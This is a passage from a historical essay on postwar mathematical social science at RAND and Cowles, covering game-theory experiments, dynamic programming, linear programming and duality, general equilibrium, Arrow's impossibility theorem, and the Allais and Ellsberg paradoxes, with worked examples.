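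The four ended with advice for future experimenters. They warned against keeping the same players together, because people treat a series of games as one larger game. Nash had made the same point about Alchian and Williams. They also recommended asymmetric games, in which no division is obviously fair. Roth considers both pieces of advice important in the later design of economic experiments.

Milnor was more pessimistic. *Milnor, Nash, and Game Theory at RAND* (2015) quotes Sylvia Nasar's biography of Nash, according to which Milnor lost interest in mathematical models of social behaviour after these experiments, mainly because the theories assumed so much rationality. In a later essay on Nash, Milnor wrote that the players' psychology and the way they interact may be crucial, so that no simple mathematical theory could be complete. According to the Econlib account, Nash abandoned game theory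 in disgust at how Alchian and Williams had played. That can't be right as it stands, since he helped to run the 1952 experiments and published a paper on two-person cooperation in 1953, which is included in *The Foundations of Game Theory*, a collection of early papers.

The seminar could also start new work quickly. The psychologist William Estes reported in a talk that people who have to guess which of two lights will flash tend to match the frequencies. If one light flashes 70 percent of the time, they choose it about 70 percent of the time and are right in 58 percent of cases (0.7² + 0.3²). They would be right in 70 percent if they always chose it. Flood says in *The Influence of Environmental Non-Stationarity in a Sequential Decision-Making Experiment* that the talk sent him back to his own old data. By November he had written up pilot experiments on a possible explanation, that people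 keep trying the poorer option when they believe the situation may change. His results supported this explanation but did not prove it.

In *Decision Processes*, his review of the seminar volume, Suppes (1955) found the papers uneven and concluded that in the theory of decisions "the easy plums have all been plucked".

### Dynamic programming

Richard Bellman also contributed to game theory, but his main work at RAND was on decisions made in stages, usually without an opponent. INFORMS credits him and a few collaborators with almost the whole early theory of dynamic programming, and dates RAND's first report on it to 1953. Bellman later said that Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, hated research, and that he chose the name to hide from Wilson that he was doing mathematics. The story is doubtful because Bellman used the name in print in 1952, before Wilson took office in 1953.

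Whatever the first decision turns out to be, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the situation it leads to. Bellman turned this into an equation:

*V*ₙ(*s*) = max over *a* of { *r*(*s*, *a*) + E[*V*ₙ₋₁(*s*′)] }.

Here *V*ₙ(*s*) is the maximum expected total reward from state *s* with *n* decisions left, *r*(*s*, *a*) is the immediate reward for action *a*, *s*′ is the next state, and E is the average over random outcomes. The value is zero when no decisions are left, so one can solve the equation backwards from the end.

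Suppose a pilot with one bomb will pass three targets in turn. Each is equally likely to be worth 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. The pilot learns a target's worth only on reaching it and cannot turn back.

1. At the third target the pilot should drop the bomb whatever the target is worth, which gives an average of 3.5.
2. At the second target, passing is worth 3.5, so the pilot should bomb a target worth 4 or more. The average from this point is (3 × 3.5 + 4 + 5 + 6)/6 = 4.25.
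3. At the first target, passing is worth 4.25, so the pilot should bomb only a 5 or a 6. The average for the whole flight is (4 × 4.25 + 5 + 6)/6, or about 4.67.

This is the same backward reasoning that leads to constant defection in the hundred-round game, and other people at RAND had used it before Bellman. Kenneth Arrow, David Blackwell and Abraham Girshick, for example, had applied it in 1949 to deciding when to stop collecting data. Bellman saw how general it was and how much computing it saved. With ten possible actions at each of twenty stages, there are 10²⁰ plans. If there are only 100 possible states, working backwards takes 20,000 evaluations (100 × 10 × 20).

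Bellman's method is hard to apply to problems with many variables because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Six variables that can each take 100 values have 10¹² combinations. Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality. His method also requires knowing the rewards and the probabilities of outcomes in advance.

Reinforcement learning deals with both problems, though without the guarantee of an exact answer. In Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, a program starts with a guess at the value of each action in each state. After every step, it moves the guess towards the reward it just received plus the estimated value of the best next action. This update is based on Bellman's equation but uses experience in place of known probabilities. Later researchers replaced the table of values with a neural network, which can estimate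 values for states the program has never encountered. The CoinRun agent's training also used a network to estimate future reward.

In 1953 Shapley extended the idea to zero-sum games whose state changes as people play. He solved them by replacing the maximum in an equation like Bellman's with the minimax value. Researchers who train several learning programs against one another still start from his model.

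Dynamic programming passes all three tests of lasting theory. Economists adopted it to study saving and investment, biologists use it to align DNA sequences, and firms use it to manage stocks of spare parts. However, it does not help with the specification problem, because it finds the best plan for whatever rewards the user specifies.

### Why the military lost interest

RAND's game theorists produced some military results. Dalkey lists a general attack-and-defence game that Shapley and a colleague solved in 1950, and several duels over when to fire missiles. To study a war between air forces, analysts played through many strategies on an analogue computer and later an IBM 701, and picked out the better ones by inspection. Dresher later published an exact solution of a simplified version. But Charles Hitch, the head of economics, called game theory "quite disappointing" for RAND's purposes,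 and work on military applications had shrunk to what Dalkey calls a trickle.

Dalkey gives two reasons. First, games with interesting military content were too hard to solve, even with few variables, and those in which both sides attack and defend looked unsolvable on any computer. Second, wars are seldom zero-sum. Both sides can lose disastrously in a nuclear war, and theories of non-zero-sum games usually assumed some form of cooperation, which seemed out of place between enemies.

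Nash's equilibrium requires no cooperation, but it could still be useless as advice. In a simple game that Dalkey describes, each side can aim mainly at the enemy's weapons or at targets such as cities. If both aim at weapons, they come out about even. If only one aims at cities, that side wins, and if both do, both are destroyed. Aiming at cities is never worse for either side and is sometimes better, so at equilibrium both do it and are destroyed. The game is close to Flood and Dresher's, which was played for pennies.

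Dalkey tried to avoid this by changing the payoffs but not the forces. He assumed that each side becomes more reluctant to accept damage as its losses approach a level from which it could not recover. With this change, the symmetric game had an equilibrium in which each side put 37.5 percent of its forces into attacking weapons and neither suffered critical damage. Dalkey admitted that this description of what the two governments wanted was probably a vast oversimplification. Real battles were too rare to test such models, so he proposed checking their results against more detailed simulations.

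Thomas Schelling, an economist who spent a year at RAND in the late 1950s, thought mathematicians were leaving out the things people use to coordinate. In one of his informal experiments, two people each write down a claim to part of $100 without communicating. They get what they claimed if the total is no more than $100, and otherwise they get nothing. Any two claims that add up to exactly $100 are an equilibrium, so Nash's theory gives no reason to prefer 50–50 to 83–17. Yet 36 of Schelling's 40 respondents claimed $50.

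Fairness might explain equal division, but it cannot explain another of Schelling's results. Three people are given the letters A, B and C, one each, and each writes all three in some order. They win only if their orders match, and the person whose letter comes first wins the most. Most people wrote ABC, including 14 of the 16 who held C and would get the smallest prize for it. A theorist who studies only the payoffs will miss the role of alphabetical order, which does not appear in them. Schelling had few respondents and the money was imaginary, but the pattern is hard to attribute to chance.

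Schelling used examples like these to study threats, promises and limited war, where rivals have some interests in common. In a later preface to *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) admitted that he had been wrong to hope the book would turn game theorists towards applications. With a few exceptions, such as Shubik, they had stayed "at the mathematical frontier".

### The return through economics

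Game theory became a standard tool of economics only in the late 1970s and the 1980s, about thirty years after Nash's proof. It had lacked some essential parts. Milnor had objected that players seldom know one another's aims. In 1967 and 1968 John Harsanyi showed how to analyse games in which they don't, by giving each player probabilities over the kinds of opponent they might face. Reinhard Selten found a way to discard equilibria that depend on threats nobody would carry out, which gave mathematical form to one of Schelling's main concerns. Government money for security research helped again, since Harsanyi and others worked on these questions for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the 1960s.

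In 1982 David Kreps and three colleagues used these tools to return to the puzzle of 1950. They showed that a selfish player may cooperate until near the end of a fixed number of rounds if there is even a small chance that the opponent is someone who returns cooperation. This fits the general pattern of play between Alchian and Williams, but not all the later evidence. Friedman and Oprea cite an experiment in which cooperation fell steadily and some survived in the last round, whereas the theory implied a sharper collapse.

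Economists also had little need for game theory in the 1950s. In the general theory of markets that Arrow and Debreu were completing, each buyer and seller is too small to affect prices, so nobody has to guess how a rival will respond. Arrow and Debreu used Nash's work to prove that their model had an equilibrium, but not to explain how people behave in it. Economists needed game theory later, when they turned to industries with a few large firms, to auctions, and to contracts between people who know different things.

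By then game theory also had practical uses. Friedman and Oprea mention a computer system of the early 1990s that let airlines change their fares quickly and watch their rivals' fares. The US Department of Justice concluded that it had helped the airlines keep prices high, at a cost to consumers of up to $2 billion. The theory of repeated games explains how airlines can do this without an open agreement, because each can respond to a rival's price cut before the rival gains much from it. In 1994 the US government began to auction radio frequencies under rules that game theorists had helped design, and the same year Nash, Harsanyi and Selten shared the Nobel prize in economics.

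## Linear programming, social choice and expected utility, 1947 to 1961

### A plan with two products

George Dantzig spent the Second World War drawing up Air Force plans on desk calculators. In 1946 he was looking for an academic job, and his Pentagon colleagues tried to keep him by challenging him to mechanize the planning. The Air Force wanted a faster way to compute schedules of deployment, training and supply.

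Dantzig (1981) recalled in *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming* that the Air Force's planners had no explicit objective. They followed ground rules from their superiors because there were far too many possible plans to compare. There are more than 10¹⁰⁰ ways, for example, to assign 70 people to 70 jobs. Dantzig thought these rules confused means with ends. He wrote that an Air Force general, if asked how to win a war, would say to build a great fleet of bombers. In mid-1947 Dantzig replaced the rules with a single weighted sum to maximize or minimize.

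Suppose a workshop earns $50 on each table and $30 on each chair. A table takes two hours of carpentry and one of painting, and a chair takes one hour of each. The workshop has 100 hours of carpentry and 80 of painting. If it makes *x* tables and *y* chairs, its problem is to

maximize 50*x* + 30*y*

subject to 2*x* + *y* ≤ 100, *x* + *y* ≤ 80, *x* ≥ 0 and *y* ≥ 0.

On a graph, the possible plans fill a four-sided figure. Profit changes at a constant rate in any direction, so at least one corner is always among the best plans. Dantzig's simplex method moves from corner to corner as long as profit rises. Starting from nothing, the workshop can make tables until it runs out of carpentry, which gives 50 tables and $2,500. From there, each chair replaces half a table, which adds $30 and loses $25, so the workshop should keep switching until it runs out of painting too, at 20 tables and 60 chairs.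 The profit is $2,800, and no neighbouring corner is better.

In June 1947 Dantzig visited Tjalling Koopmans at Cowles, expecting economists to have a method already. He learned that they had none and devised his own that summer. Koopmans became the method's chief advocate among economists and also named it. When both men visited RAND in the summer of 1948, Koopmans suggested on a walk near the beach that Dantzig shorten his phrase "programming in a linear structure" to "linear programming".

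### Dual prices and games

On 3 October 1947 Dantzig took the linear programming problem to John von Neumann, who told him to get to the point and then lectured him for an hour and a half on its mathematics, including duality, which Dantzig had not heard of before. Von Neumann had just finished a book on game theory and guessed that linear programming and game theory were equivalent.

To see what duality means, imagine that someone offers to rent all the workshop's hours, at *u* dollars an hour for carpentry and *v* for painting. The workshop should refuse unless the hours in a table bring in at least $50 and the hours in a chair at least $30. The cheapest acceptable offer is the solution to a second linear program:

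minimize 100*u* + 80*v*

subject to 2*u* + *v* ≥ 50, *u* + *v* ≥ 30, *u* ≥ 0 and *v* ≥ 0.

The answer is *u* = 20 and *v* = 10, for a total of $2,800, which is also the highest profit. This is no accident. For any possible plan and any acceptable offer,

50*x* + 30*y* ≤ (2*u* + *v*)*x* + (*u* + *v*)*y* = *u*(2*x* + *y*) + *v*(*x* + *y*) ≤ 100*u* + 80*v*.

No plan can earn more than an acceptable offer costs, so if the two totals are equal, both are the best possible. The duality theorem guarantees that such a pair exists whenever each problem has a solution within its limits.

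The manager can also use the dual prices to see how much extra hours would be worth. With 101 hours of carpentry, the workshop could make 21 tables and 59 chairs and earn $2,820, which is $20 more. The $20 price holds for any amount of carpentry between 80 and 160 hours. Beyond 160, extra carpentry is worth nothing because painting is the only limit.

Adler, Bullinger and Vazirani (2024), in *A Generalization of von Neumann's Reduction from the Assignment Problem*, show how to turn such a plan into a zero-sum game. To earn $12,000 from tables alone, the workshop would need 4.8 times its carpentry hours and 3 times its painting hours. From chairs alone it would need 4 times and 5 times. Let a planner choose a product while an opponent chooses a resource, and let the planner pay the opponent the corresponding number:

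| | Tables | Chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Carpentry | 4.8 | 4 |
| Painting | 3 | 5 |

The planner should choose tables with probability 5/14 and chairs with probability 9/14, their shares of the $2,800 profit in the best plan ($1,000 and $1,800). The opponent should choose carpentry with probability 5/7, the share of the $2,800 that the dual prices assign to carpentry. The value of the game is 30/7, and $12,000 divided by 30/7 is $2,800.

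The minimax theorem follows easily from linear programming duality. Deriving duality from the minimax theorem was harder. In *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, von Stengel (2022) points out that Dantzig's 1951 proof needed an extra assumption, as Dantzig knew. Ilan Adler removed the need for that assumption only in 2013. By then people had been using both theories for decades, and the incomplete proof had done them no harm because the assumption mattered only in special cases.

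When Dantzig presented linear programming to the Econometric Society, the statistician Harold Hotelling objected that we all know the world is nonlinear. Von Neumann defended Dantzig, saying that he had stated his axioms and that people should use the method only where those axioms held. Dantzig later agreed that the world is nonlinear, but concluded that linear inequalities approximate most of the relations that planners encounter.

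According to INFORMS's *George Dantzig*, Dantzig's group worked its first two problems, the cheapest adequate diet and the Berlin Airlift, by hand. In 1952 Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Bob Mellon applied the method to blending gasoline, and in 1954 William Orchard-Hays of RAND wrote the first software good enough for business. Dantzig says in *Linear Programming* that commercial uses soon eclipsed the military ones. In 1981 he still described his original assignment, planning a large operation as it changes over time, as unsolved. The method helped the Air Force, but oil refiners had an easier problem and benefited more.

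### The June 1949 conference

About fifty people came to Chicago from 20 to 24 June 1949 for the Cowles conference on activity analysis, Koopmans's theory of production. RAND paid for the conference and the research behind it, as Wolfowitz (1952) notes in a review of the resulting book, *Activity analysis of production and allocation*. Koopmans thought of his guests as groups. Albert Tucker, Harold Kuhn and David Gale represented the Princeton mathematicians, Kenneth Arrow and Herbert Simon were in the Cowles group, and Dantzig came with people from the Air Force and RAND. Paul Samuelson, who was visiting RAND that spring, also gave a paper. Düppe and Weintraub count thirty-four papers, twenty-five of which are in the book. Von Neumann was invited but did not attend. Wassily Leontief of Harvard was also absent, although much of the discussion was about his work.

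Leontief described an economy by a table of how much each industry buys from every other. He assumed that each industry uses its inputs in fixed proportions, which most economists found hard to believe, because a firm can usually replace some labour with machines. Samuelson offered a partial defence for the case where each industry makes one product, larger scale brings no savings, and labour is the only input that nobody produces. He showed that each industry's best proportions then stay the same whatever mix of goods consumers want, even if the industry has many others to choose from. The book has three proofs of this theorem, by Samuelson, Koopmans and Arrow. Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who worked with Leontief, then claimed to have found it too, and Samuelson wondered why nobody had found it sooner.

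Koopmans had trouble deciding what to call the dual prices. In a March 1950 letter to Samuelson, he considered "shadow prices", "accounting prices", "efficiency prices" and even a return to "value". A carpentry hour in the workshop is worth $20 although nobody buys or sells it, so a central planner could use such prices as well as a market could. Düppe and Weintraub think Koopmans was nervous because economic planning had become politically dangerous in the United States. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had worked out the main ideas of linear programming in 1939, but hardly anyone noticed. Kantorovich and Koopmans shared the 1975 Nobel prize in economics, which Koopmans hesitated to accept because he thought Dantzig deserved an equal share.

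Few economists paid attention to the conference at the time. In another review of the book, also titled *Activity Analysis of Production and Allocation*, Barna (1954) praised the theory but found the chapters on crop rotation, aircraft and shipping disappointing. Those chapters were mostly about how one might apply the method, and Barna thought it would take another book to convince the people who would have to use it. Only Oskar Morgenstern, von Neumann's co-author, seems to have challenged the general approach, in a three-page paper on how inaccurate economic data are.

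The conference had more influence on pure theory. The guests assumed that economists should prove their claims rigorously, and they got used to the geometry of convex sets, which contain the whole line segment between any two of their points. Arrow and Gerard Debreu needed both for their work on markets.

### Do market-clearing prices exist?

In the 1870s Léon Walras described an economy as a system of equations that set supply equal to demand in every market. Economists usually counted the equations and the unknown prices and, if the numbers matched, assumed that a solution existed. But a system with as many equations as unknowns can have no solution, or only one with negative prices. Abraham Wald proved in Vienna in the 1930s that solutions exist in some special cases.

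Takami describes how the general proof came about. Arrow sent Cowles a paper on the problem in the autumn of 1951. Debreu, who was on the staff, told Koopmans that he was working on something similar, and Koopmans handed him Arrow's paper. Debreu wrote to Arrow, who suggested that they publish together. Lionel McKenzie, who had attended lectures by Marschak and Koopmans in Chicago, published his own proof before their article appeared in 1954.

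Arrow and Debreu treated the economy as a game, roughly as follows:

1. Each household chooses the goods it likes best among those it can afford, and each firm chooses its most profitable plan.
2. An imaginary extra player chooses the prices. This player's payoff is the value of excess demand, meaning the amounts that people want to buy minus the amounts on offer, multiplied by the prices.
3. An extension of Nash's theorem, which Debreu had proved in 1952, shows that the game has an equilibrium. (Nash's own theorem wouldn't do, because what a household can afford depends on the prices.)
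4. Households spend everything they have, so the total value of excess demand is zero. If buyers wanted more of some good than was on offer, the extra player could have done better than zero by putting all the weight on that good's price. At equilibrium, therefore, no good is short, and any good left over has a price of zero.

The proof requires that firms gain nothing from larger scale, that households like mixtures at least as well as extremes, and that every household has something to sell. With economies of scale, a firm might supply nothing at one price and a huge amount at a slightly higher one, skipping the quantity people want. The model also requires a market for every good at every date and in every contingency, such as a market for umbrellas to be delivered next Tuesday if it rains.

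Nothing in the proof shows that an actual market would find these prices. Economists had long imagined that it would do so by raising the price of anything in short supply and cutting the price of anything in surplus. In 1960 Herbert Scarf, a mathematician who had worked at RAND, published an example in which this never succeeds. There are three goods and three people. The first person owns one unit of good 1 and wants goods 1 and 2 in equal amounts. The second owns a unit of good 2 and wants goods 2 and 3 in equal amounts, and the third owns a unit of good 3 and wants goods 3 and 1. The excess demand for good 1 is then

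*z*₁ = *p*₃/(*p*₁ + *p*₃) − *p*₂/(*p*₁ + *p*₂),

and the formulas for the other two follow the same pattern. Markets clear only when all three prices are equal. Now let each price rise or fall at a rate equal to the excess demand for its good. A little algebra shows that two quantities never change: the sum of the squared prices and the product of the prices. Suppose the prices start at 1, 1 and 2. The squares add up to 6 and the product is 2. Three equal prices whose squares add up to 6 would each have to be √2, but their product is about 2.83. The prices can never get there, and they go round in a loop forever.

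The three people in Scarf's example want goods in rigid proportions. Between 1972 and 1974 Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Debreu showed that the theory gives little reason to expect ordinary demand to behave better. Almost any continuous formula for excess demand, if it depends only on relative prices and makes the total value of excess demand zero, matches exactly the excess demand of some group of perfectly rational households, as long as no price is too close to zero. An economy of such households could therefore have many equilibria or cycle like Scarf's, and the total demand for a good could rise with its price.

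When Arrow began thinking about general equilibrium after the war, he hoped, among other things, to supply a theoretical model for econometric estimation. The results of the 1970s were a serious setback for this purpose, because an econometrician who has only market totals gets very little help from the assumption that everyone is rational. Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed in 1996 that data on each household's income, as well as on prices and totals, can still contradict the theory, so economists go too far when they conclude, as they sometimes do, that in general equilibrium "anything goes".

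The theory did better at Walras's original purpose, checking that a description of many connected markets is consistent. It also had uses that nobody had planned. Arrow showed in 1953 that securities which pay out in only one contingency could replace most of the imaginary markets, and the encyclopedia entry *Arrow, Kenneth Joseph (born 1921)* calls this approach to uncertainty a cornerstone of modern finance theory. Scarf, who moved to Cowles at Yale, found a way to compute equilibrium prices, and economists used it to estimate the effects of taxes and tariffs. These estimates depend on the demand formulas the economists assume, much as Klein's did.

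### Helmer's question

When Arrow visited RAND in the summer of 1948, its game theorists were applying their theory to the United States and the Soviet Union. Olaf Helmer, a philosopher on the staff, told Arrow that this bothered him because the theory derived a player's payoffs from an individual's preferences, and a country is not an individual.

In Kelly (1987), *An Interview with Kenneth J. Arrow*, Arrow recalls telling Helmer that economists had already dealt with this. Abram Bergson had introduced a "social welfare function" to rank outcomes for a whole society. Helmer asked for a written explanation. When Arrow sat down to write it, he found that he needed a rule for getting society's ranking from the rankings of its members. The obvious rule was majority voting, and he already knew what was wrong with it. He had run into the trouble a few years earlier, when he tried to work out how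 shareholders with different expectations would choose an investment. Suppose three voters rank three options like this:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, so majority voting produces no consistent ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet had described such cycles in the eighteenth century, but Arrow did not know his work.

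Arrow assumed that he would just have to be more ingenious, and tried one rule after another. After about a week he could show that none would work under rather strict conditions. The full proof came to him a couple of weeks later, on a night when he was sleeping badly. In the form economists now use, the theorem is about rules that give a group a consistent ranking of three or more options, and it has four conditions:

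- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two. (This is independence of irrelevant alternatives.)
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always become the group's.

No rule meets all four. Most practical rules break the independence condition. Suppose each voter gives two points to the best option, one to the middle and none to the worst. If three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, then B beats A by 7 points to 6. If the two then switch to ranking B, A, C, then A beats B by 8 to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

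In the proof, a group is decisive if it gets its way on every pair of options, even when everyone else disagrees. The unanimity condition makes the whole electorate decisive.

First, if a group gets its way against everyone else on just one pair, say *x* over *y*, then it is decisive. Suppose the group ranks *x*, *y*, *z* in that order, where *z* is any third option, and everyone else puts *y* above both *x* and *z*. Society then ranks *x* over *y* because the group does, and *y* over *z* because everyone does, so it must rank *x* over *z*. The others could have ranked *x* and *z* either way, so the group gets its way on that pair too. Repeating the argument covers all the pairs.

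The next step splits a decisive group in two. One part ranks *x*, *y*, *z*, the other part ranks *y*, *z*, *x*, and everyone outside the group ranks *z*, *x*, *y*, as in the three-voter cycle. Society ranks *y* over *z*, because the whole group does. If society also ranks *x* over *z*, the first part gets its way against everyone else and is decisive. If it doesn't, it must rank *y* over *x*, and the second part is decisive. Either way a smaller group is decisive, and the splitting can continue until one person is left, who is a dictator.

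Arrow's first version of the theorem had slightly different conditions and a mistake, which Julian Blau found in 1957. Arrow saw at once that he could repair it by requiring the rule to handle every combination of rankings. Koopmans thought "impossibility theorem" was too pessimistic, so Arrow called it a possibility theorem to please him. At the Econometric Society meeting where Arrow presented it, with Klein in the chair, a Canadian economist complained that freedom was missing from the list of values. According to someone who was there, the economist left the room saying that Klein and Arrow were communists.

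Wikipedia's *Arrow's impossibility theorem* quotes Arrow's later view of ranked voting systems: "All I proved is that all can work badly at times." Majority voting, for example, produces no cycles if voters can place the options on a line from left to right and each likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Arrow worked this out at Cowles before the summer at RAND, but then found that Duncan Black had just published it. A rule can also ask voters to rate the options instead of ranking them, although someone then has to decide whether one person's 8 out of 10 means the same as another's.

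Helmer got an answer, though probably not one that helped RAND. The theorem gives a good reason to doubt that a democracy has preferences the way a person does. Analysts could still treat a government as a single player by assuming that a few leaders made the decisions, and they went on doing so. The theorem mattered much more to students of voting and to welfare economists, who had been arguing for years about the basis of economic policy. Arrow had not been looking for such a result. He had spent about two years on an ambitious thesis that would redo the standard book on general equilibrium, and had thought of voting puzzles as an amusing distraction.

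### Expected utility as advice

Game theorists need numbers for payoffs, because a player who chooses at random has to average them, and one cannot average "best" and "second best". Von Neumann and Morgenstern justified the numbers in 1947, in an appendix to the second edition of their book, by deriving them from a person's choices among gambles. In 1950 Jacob Marschak at Cowles published a clearer version. It uses three main axioms:

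- Ordering. A person can compare any two gambles, and the comparisons are consistent: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
- Continuity. If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence. If A is better than B, then a chance *p* of A, with C otherwise, is better than the same chance of B, with C otherwise.

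Anyone whose preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms acts as if they had a utility *u*(*x*) for each outcome and chose the gamble with the highest average utility, Σ *pᵢu*(*xᵢ*), where *pᵢ* is the probability of outcome *xᵢ*. We can measure *u* by setting the utility of $0 at 0 and of $1,000 at 1. If someone is indifferent between $400 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or nothing, then $400 has a utility of 0.5 for them.

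Marschak offered the axioms as advice. He argued that people's failure to follow them doesn't refute them, just as mistakes in arithmetic don't refute arithmetic. Leonard Savage, a statistician at Chicago, took the same view in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) and removed the need for known probabilities. In Savage's system, a person only has to compare acts whose results depend on what turns out to be true. If the comparisons satisfy his axioms, they reveal both the person's utilities and the probabilities the person assigns to events. The most important axiom is the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same result whenever some event happens, that result should make no difference to the choice between them.

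### Allais and Ellsberg

At a conference in Paris in 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais attacked this theory with a pair of choices. Imagine a lottery with 100 tickets and prizes in millions of francs (100 million was then a little under $300,000):

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gamble B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| Gamble C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
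| Gamble D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people prefer A to B because A is certain, and D to C because the chances are nearly equal and the prize is five times as large. No utilities fit both choices, because choosing A over B implies that 0.11*u*(100) is greater than 0.10*u*(500) + 0.01*u*(0), and choosing D over C implies the reverse. The table shows how these choices conflict with the sure-thing principle. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, and the two choices are identical on the remaining tickets.

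Savage himself chose A and D when Allais first put the question to him. He then arranged the gambles by ticket, as above, decided that he really preferred C to D, and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

Defenders of the theory can take the argument further. Suppose someone first reveals whether the winning ticket is between 12 and 100, and you choose only if it isn't. You then face 100 million for certain or a 10 in 11 chance of 500 million, whatever the other tickets would have paid. The defenders can ask why a prize you can no longer win should affect your choice. Allais's supporters reply that getting nothing feels worse after turning down a certain fortune, so the outcomes are not really the same. But one can explain any choice by adding enough feelings to the outcomes. Arrow raised a similar worry about theories of rights in the interview with Kelly, where he said that if people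 have preferences over enough things, "then anything that happens can be defended".

Later experiments found that Allais's pattern is common and doesn't require huge sums. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported that 82 percent of their respondents preferred 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain to a gamble with a 33 percent chance of 2,500, a 66 percent chance of 2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Yet 83 percent preferred a 33 percent chance of 2,500 to a 34 percent chance of 2,400. In an earlier experiment by Paul Slovic and Tversky, most people stuck to their choices after reading arguments on both sides, so these choices were not simply slips like errors in arithmetic.

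Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at RAND, instead challenged Savage's account of probability. In 1961 he described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Given a choice between betting $100 on red and betting it on black, most people choose red. Given a choice between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", most choose "black or yellow". The first choice suggests that they think red is more likely than black, but the second suggests the opposite. People seem to prefer bets with known odds, a preference that Savage's theory does not allow.

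Ellsberg tried these bets on his colleagues. Debreu and Samuelson kept to the axioms, or said they would, while Marschak and Norman Dalkey cheerfully violated them. Savage violated them too, and Ellsberg wrote that he had been reluctant to test him again.

Howard Raiffa, who was himself tempted by Ellsberg's choices, replied by comparing two plans that depend on the toss of a fair coin. Under the first, you bet on red if the coin lands heads and on "black or yellow" if it lands tails, which are the two popular choices. Under the second, you bet on black if it lands heads and on "red or yellow" if it lands tails. Someone who prefers red to black, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", ought to prefer the first plan. But whatever the colour of the ball, each plan wins on exactly one side of the coin, so both give an even chance of $100. This is a strong argument against treating the popular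 choices as rational. However, it assumes that a preference between two bets survives when a coin decides which pair of bets applies, and an opponent of the independence axiom can reject that assumption.

Two families of theories now compete with expected utility. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, first published in 1979, is meant to describe how people behave. People judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, feel losses more strongly than gains, and give small probabilities too much weight. This explains why a 1 percent chance of getting nothing matters so much to people when the alternative is a certain fortune. The original version implied that people might choose a gamble that was plainly worse than another. John Quiggin showed in 1982 how to avoid this by weighting outcomes according to their rank, and Kahneman and Tversky adopted a similar method in 1992.

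In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed that people facing unknown odds consider a range of probabilities and judge each act by the worst of them. In Ellsberg's urn, the chance of drawing black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. The lowest chance of winning is therefore 1/3 for a bet on red and 0 for black, and 1/3 for "red or yellow" and 2/3 for "black or yellow". The rule ranks red above black and "black or yellow" above "red or yellow", as most people do. It is extremely cautious, since it ignores everything except the worst case.

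Expected utility, then, fails predictably as a description of how people choose. But Marschak and Savage wanted it mainly as advice, and it has held up better in that role. Game theorists still use it for payoffs, and it has some use in medicine. Health economists may ask patients what risk of death they would accept for a complete cure. A patient who would accept a risk of up to 20 percent gives life with the illness a utility of 0.8, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. The answers help health services compare treatments, but patients who overweight certainty, as Allais's example suggests many do, will make their illness look milder than it is.

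## Why the institutes were productive

Most of the results in the last three sections came from a few dozen people between about 1943 and 1960. People usually credit one of six things for this: the researchers' freedom, a tolerance for odd people, the problems a client brought them, the mathematicians available after the war, mathematics that was ready to be discovered, or military money. Several of these could be true at once, but they lead to different advice. A patron who credits the researchers' freedom will pay good people and leave them alone, which would be a mistake if the best ideas came from working for a demanding client.

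### Freedom and spare money

Rescher attributes RAND's productivity to the freedom it gave the people it hired to find their own problems. He thinks its managers accepted research with no military use as part of the overhead of a first-rate institute. He was struck that some of RAND's most influential people were logicians and social scientists. Coyne and Bills note that he also saw no reason why the same arrangement should not work elsewhere.

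Freedom to choose research topics had already produced little at Cowles, where the Colorado staff followed their own interests for five years. RAND's departments also varied in their success under the same contract. Hounshell judges that electronics, the second largest in 1949, never distinguished itself as some of the others did. And Dantzig was working on an assignment in a Pentagon office when he developed linear programming.

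The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton gives its professors even more freedom, since they have no teaching or other duties. Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, said in a 1986 talk that it had ruined more good scientists than any institution had created, because people don't do their best work in the conditions they think they want. His criticism is unfair to an institute that employed von Neumann while he wrote his book on game theory. The institute also tends to appoint people after their best work, so many of them would have done less well afterwards anywhere.

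But researchers who are free to choose a better problem don't always do so. At Bell Labs, Hamming used to join other people's lunch tables and ask whether they were working on the most important problem, and if not, why not. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, retells this in ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future* and blames inertia for much of the gap between what people work on and what they think matters most.

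### Odd people and weak controls

Mie Augier, James March and Andrew Marshall offer a more detailed account in *The Flaring of Intellectual Outliers* (2015). They argue that RAND in its early years had five things in its favour:

- a belief that fundamental research would lead to practical ideas
- a mood of urgency and optimism
- a welcome for ambitious rebels
- a habit of hiring "intellectual cronies"
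- a mixture of people from different fields

The cronies were friends and former colleagues whom RAND's researchers knew to be exceptionally clever. Lee (2015), in an account of the article for Stanford's business school, says that hiring them made it easier for people to trust one another and work together. This is partly an insiders' view, since Marshall, who had tested Klein's model for Cowles, spent more than twenty years at RAND, and March was a consultant there in the 1960s.

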